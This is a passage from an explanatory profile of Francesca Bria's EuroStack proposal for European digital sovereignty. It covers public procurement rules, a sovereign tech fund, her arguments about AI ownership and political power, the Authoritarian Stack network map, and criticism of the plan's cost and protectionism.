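| New European Bauhaus expert group, chair | Advises the Commission on sustainable design and the Green Deal, the EU's climate programme | Mid-2025 or later |
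| UN-Habitat, senior adviser | Runs the UN's work on cities, on which she advises about digital rights | Mid-2025 or later |
| ESIR, a Commission expert group, member | Advises on the economic and social effects of research | During her time at the fund |

She therefore still held the first two posts in May 2026. The Bauhaus and UN-Habitat roles are missing from that month's biography, but it is short, so she may still have held them too.

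The European Innovation Council's programme gives grants to young technology companies and buys shares in them. Bria's seat is on the council's board, which advises on priorities but doesn't choose which companies receive funding. Internazionale, however, places her on the committee of a separate body, the executive agency that administers the programme.

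## What does she propose with EuroStack, and what does she say about AI and power?

EuroStack extends to all of Europe the approach Bria used in Barcelona, where the city set conditions for its technology suppliers. It adds a public investment fund like the one she chaired in Rome but larger.

### From a blog post to a plan

Bria coined the name "EuroStack" in a December 2023 blog post about European AI. In September 2024 she presented the idea in Brussels at a conference she organised with Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist, and Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging app Signal. Members of the European Parliament from several parties supported the event. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned a full report, which Bria, Timmers and Gernone (2025) published as *EuroStack* on 13 February 2025.

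Bria led the project, with Paul Timmers and Fausto Gernone as the other lead authors. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and Stiftung Mercator, where Bria was then a fellow, supported the report. CEPS also credits three researchers whom the report lists as contributing experts. The other contributors included Denis "Jaromil" Roio, who had directed DECODE's technical work, and managers from European software companies, which would gain from rules that favour European suppliers.

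A separate industry campaign is also called EuroStack. Caffarra had published her own pitch before Bria's report came out, according to Open Future's *EuroStack* (2025). On its website, the campaign calls itself a "broad independent non-lobby movement", although its stated purpose is to push the European Parliament and Commission to act. Caffarra and Sebastiano Toffaletti, who heads an association of small digital firms, both claim the trademark, according to Cliffipedia, a copy of Wikipedia. Both also helped with Bria's report.

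The confusion matters when people count EuroStack's supporters. In *Reclaiming Europe’s Digital Sovereignty*, an October 2025 essay for the magazine Noema, Bria claims that more than 200 European businesses back EuroStack. She doesn't say whether they support her report's spending plan or only the general cause.

### What the plan contains

Bria and colleagues estimate that Europe imports over 80 per cent of its digital technology. They divide digital technology into seven layers: raw materials and energy, chips, networks, connected devices, cloud, software, and data and AI. They expect growth in one layer to help the others. For example, if public bodies buy more from a European cloud company, the company can order more European chips, provided they are good enough.

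The quickest measure is a "Europe-first" rule for public purchasing, which would require public bodies to buy European technology or explain why they hadn't. By 2030, half of public cloud spending would go to EU-based providers, and half of the processors in critical infrastructure, defence and public administration would be European-made. Governments would spend €500 million a year on European cloud services for five to seven years to help establish the market.

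The cloud target is demanding, because Europe's largest provider has only 2 per cent of the European market. The chip target looks much harder, because Europe makes about 9 per cent of the world's chips and Intel had already delayed a €30 billion factory in Germany when the report came out.

A European Sovereign Tech Fund would invest in companies and take shares in the most important ones, partly to prevent foreign takeovers. It would start with €10 billion and grow to €150 billion over five years and €300 billion over ten. The money would come from governments, public banks and private investors. Some of the first €10 billion would pay for working demonstrations of European services, chosen through an open competition.

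The plan also covers shared data and computing. Public supercomputers would train open AI models for European languages and industries. Small firms would get vouchers for cloud services and advice on AI. Data trusts would manage public-interest data under common rules, much like Barcelona's data commons but across the EU.

Work on all of this would start in the first year, with a review in the third. Most of the targets are for 2030, and Bria and colleagues expect the plan to take more than a decade. They also wanted public services and critical infrastructure to use open-source software by 2026, and to make it compulsory where necessary. That date was unrealistic from the start, since Barcelona had found it hard to replace office software in a single city council.

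### One hospital, seven layers

Suppose a public hospital uses an AI assistant that summarises patients' records and drafts letters to their family doctors. The hospital chose the assistant, but other organisations control most of what it runs on.

| Layer | Who controls it today | What EuroStack would change |
|---|---|---|
| Data and AI | The hospital keeps the records, but an American company probably owns the model | An open European model, improved jointly by many hospitals |
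| Software | Microsoft, Apple and Google have over 90 per cent of Europe's operating system market | Open-source software first |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft and Google have almost 70 per cent of the European market | A European provider, under European law |
| Connected devices | The makers of the hospital's computers and monitors | Simpler rules and a European security label |
| Networks | Telecoms companies, with strong European firms such as Orange, Nokia and Ericsson | Faster networks, with more computing close to the hospital |
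| Chips | Often Nvidia as designer and Taiwan's TSMC as manufacturer | More European processors in public systems |
| Raw materials and energy | China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths | More suppliers, more recycling and lower energy use |

Hospitals could improve the model together through federated learning. Each hospital would train a copy on its own records and send back only the changes to the model, so the records would never leave the hospital.

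The move to a European cloud would probably make the most difference. The US CLOUD Act can require American cloud companies to hand over data they store abroad if American authorities get a warrant or a similar legal order. Bria (2026), in *Digital sovereignty and a new multilateralism for the AI era*, describes this more broadly, as a general duty to give data to the US government. Even with the requirement for a legal order, a European hospital would have little say in whether the authorities got one.

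The hospital would still depend on foreign chips, but that dependence is less urgent, because the chips already in European data centres would keep working for years if Nvidia stopped selling to Europe. If an American cloud company closed the hospital's account, the assistant could stop working the same day.

### Her argument about AI and power

Bria wrote her Noema essay in reply to Benjamin Bratton, a theorist of technology who had accused Europe of regulating first and building later, if at all. Bratton also thought critics of technology had talked Europe out of innovating. Bria instead blames three decades in which European governments avoided long-term public investment while the United States subsidised its technology industry.

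She begins by noting that Europeans own only 4 per cent of the world's cloud infrastructure and that American companies control nearly all the large AI models. TSMC has 64 per cent of the world's capacity for making chips to other companies' designs. Few organisations can train or run the most advanced AI without buying from this small group of companies.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that had reportedly needed less than $6 million of computing to train. Bria takes this as a sign that Europe can build good AI without the largest data centres. But if good models are that cheap to train, the owners of those data centres also have less power than she suggests, at least over training. Running a model for millions of people still takes many chips.

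Bria argues that ownership brings political power. She warns that one executive order in Washington could cut off systems that European hospitals, industries and elections rely on. She cites a smaller cut-off at the International Criminal Court, whose prosecutor lost access to a Microsoft email account after US sanctions. Microsoft denies suspending services to the court itself, so the case is better evidence of pressure on suppliers than of a shutdown.

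Owners can also influence what AI systems tell people. Donald Trump has ordered federal agencies not to buy what he calls "woke AI", and his government wants to export American AI as a complete package. Bria concludes that Europeans who only use this technology will absorb the political choices built into it. Bratton proposes that Europe instead concentrate on spreading the use of AI, which Bria calls "the efficient distribution of dependency".

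Bria supports Europe's technology laws but thinks they need better enforcement and an industrial policy behind them. She argues that Washington can punish Europe for enforcing its rules, and points to Trump's threat of tariffs on countries that regulate American technology firms. In December 2025 the United States also imposed a visa ban on Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner behind the Digital Services Act. If Europe owned its own cloud, the United States could no longer threaten to cut off its service, but it could still impose tariffs and visa bans.

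Finally, Bria argues that governments can build an alternative. She notes that American public money paid for much of the research behind the internet, GPS and touchscreens. That shows public investment can create an industry, but European companies would now have to compete with firms that are already enormous. Her evidence from Barcelona is weaker. She writes that 70 per cent of city decisions came from citizens' deliberation on Decidim. That claim is far too broad for a site that began by consulting residents on one four-year plan.

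She sums up her view of infrastructure in a slogan: "Whoever builds it, owns it. Whoever owns it, governs it." Her report contains two counterexamples. Foreign investors bought the chip designer ARM and the AI company DeepMind, which were both built in Britain. The EU also governs American platforms to some extent without owning them. Owning infrastructure would still give Europe more control.

Bria asks Europe to work with other governments to align their AI safety rules, so that people have similar protection everywhere. She also wants international standards to cover safety evaluations, privacy, transparency and the reporting of computing power. In these recommendations, she doesn't specify which dangers the evaluations should look for. When she writes about control of AI in these essays, she means control by governments and companies, rather than the question of whether people could lose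 control of AI systems.

### The Authoritarian Stack

In November 2025 Bria launched the Authoritarian Stack, a map of the firms, investors and politicians that she says are moving state functions onto private platforms. At launch it had 245 actors, thousands of connections and $45 billion in financial flows, according to FES Future of Work's *The Authoritarian Stack* (2025). German Missions in Canada's *The Authoritarian Stack* (2025) puts the number of actors at over 250.

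The Autonomy Institute, a British research group, scraped millions of web pages for the data. It usually collects company filings, donations, contracts and web pages, then has language models pick out names and the links between them. This is a sensible way to search more documents than people could read, but language models make mistakes, so the map's accuracy depends on the checks that followed. FES describes the connections as verified.

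In *The Authoritarian Stack*, Bria lists the kinds of link on the map: flows of capital, government contracts, ideological alliances and "institutional capture", which includes people moving from a company into a government post. The team sorted the actors and links into five layers: doctrine, regulation, capital, infrastructure and key sectors such as defence.

Her main example is Palantir, the data company co-founded by the investor Peter Thiel. In 2025 the US Army signed a contract with Palantir worth up to $10 billion. Thiel gave $15 million to support J.D. Vance's 2022 Senate campaign, and Vance is now vice-president. In Britain, Palantir has a £330 million contract to provide a data platform for the National Health Service.

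A map like this can prove that a contract exists or that a donor gave money to a candidate, and it can show the public how often the same few investors appear. It can't prove that Vance acts on Thiel's wishes or that the people on it share a plan. Bria writes that the Army deal "transferred core sovereign security functions" to Palantir, but according to the project's own text, copied in Engage!'s *The Authoritarian Stack 2* (2025), the deal combined 75 existing procurement agreements. The Army may well have become more dependent on Palantir, but a contract alone doesn't show who makes the decisions.

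The choice of actors also affects the result. The team set out to map one political network, so the people on the map were likely to have many ties to each other. A similar map of older defence companies such as Lockheed Martin would help show whether Palantir's ties to government are unusual. Ideological alliances are the hardest links to judge, since two people can share an idea without working together. The $45 billion total is also hard to interpret, because investments and government contracts are different kinds of payment.

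Both of the project's funders have political commitments. The Friedrich Ebert Foundation (FES), which runs FES Future of Work, is close to Germany's Social Democrats, and the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation is close to the party Die Linke. The project was advocacy as well as research, though that doesn't make the data wrong. In March 2026 FES took its warning about American technology to politicians and ministries in Berlin, according to FES Future of Work's *The Authoritarian Stack*, which recommends EuroStack as a remedy but accepts that full autonomy isn't realistic.

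### Objections and replies

Radic (2025), in *Digital Sovereignty*, suggests that reducing Europe's dependence on foreign technology may be a "luxury belief", an idea that sounds admirable to its supporters but leaves other people to pay. EuroStack's €300 billion, from public and private sources combined, comes to €30 billion a year. That is a lot for Europe to raise, and it may still be too little to reach the targets. Intel's German factory alone would have used up a year's budget, and American investors put €62.5 billion into AI start-ups in 2023.

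The €300 billion also looks more like a fundraising target than an estimate of what the plan would cost. Bria and colleagues base it on an estimate by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, that Europe needs an extra €150 billion for digital technology between 2025 and 2030. They leave the detailed allocation of money and responsibility to a later version of the plan. Martin Hullin (2025) of the Bertelsmann Stiftung argues that Europe should reduce its dependence step by step, by making targeted investments and building up knowledge.

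Bria and colleagues call complete self-sufficiency neither feasible nor desirable, so EuroStack is a poor match for the common complaint that supporters of digital sovereignty want Europe to make everything itself. The Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI* criticises European debates for confusing sovereignty with self-sufficiency. Bria also proposes partnerships with India, Brazil and African countries, and subsidised computing for developing countries.

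Bria denies that EuroStack is protectionist, but her critics have the better case on this point. A rule that reserves half of public cloud spending for EU-based companies protects those companies from competition. That protection may be justified if it keeps hospitals running during a political dispute.

It could also leave public bodies with weaker products. Bria admits that Mistral, Europe's leading AI start-up, is worth a fraction of OpenAI and relies on Nvidia chips and American cloud services. She expects more European customers to help such companies grow. But the Europe-first principle allows exceptions only after assessing the risks to Europe's autonomy. If an American assistant made fewer mistakes in patients' letters, the hospital would need to be able to choose it for that reason, which the principle as written doesn't clearly allow.

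Other critics think Europe needs bargaining power more than its own version of everything. The best example of such power is ASML, the Dutch company with a monopoly on the most advanced chip-printing machines. Brussels Signal's *EU digital sovereignty is a grand delusion in a sharper suit* (2026) argues that ASML grew out of decades of engineering, patient investment and supplier networks, without any digital sovereignty programme.

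One company like ASML may give Europe more influence than a second-best product in every layer. But Bria cites the Dutch limits on ASML's exports as a sign of how far American rules reach into European industry. Europe can't easily threaten to withhold ASML's machines while its hospitals and ministries run on American clouds. That is a good reason to build up European cloud services first, but a weaker reason to spend heavily on all seven layers at once.

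### The EU's own plan

In June 2026 the European Commission presented a technology sovereignty package, which Brussels Signal describes as an attempt to reduce Europe's dependence on American Big Tech. That is also EuroStack's main aim. Brussels Signal complains that the EU relies on legislation and funding programmes, a criticism that would also apply to much of Bria's plan.

A shared aim is weak evidence that Bria influenced the package. The EU already had a Chips Act, public supercomputers and a programme of AI Factories when her report came out, and she built her plan on them. The report also lists a Cloud and AI Development Act among the EU policies that affect the stack. The evidence would be stronger if the Commission had adopted one of her more distinctive proposals, such as the 50 per cent target for public cloud spending or the €300 billion fund.

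Bria says that France and Germany have endorsed EuroStack in their national strategies, which would be a more direct sign of influence. The two countries' leaders also presided over a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin in November 2025. Filer and Turrini (2025) responded in *Europe's digital sovereignty crossroads* by urging Europe to treat sovereignty as a means to resilience and growth, and to stop equating it with technological control. The European Parliament and national governments would have to approve any new EU law on the subject before it could change what hospitals buy.
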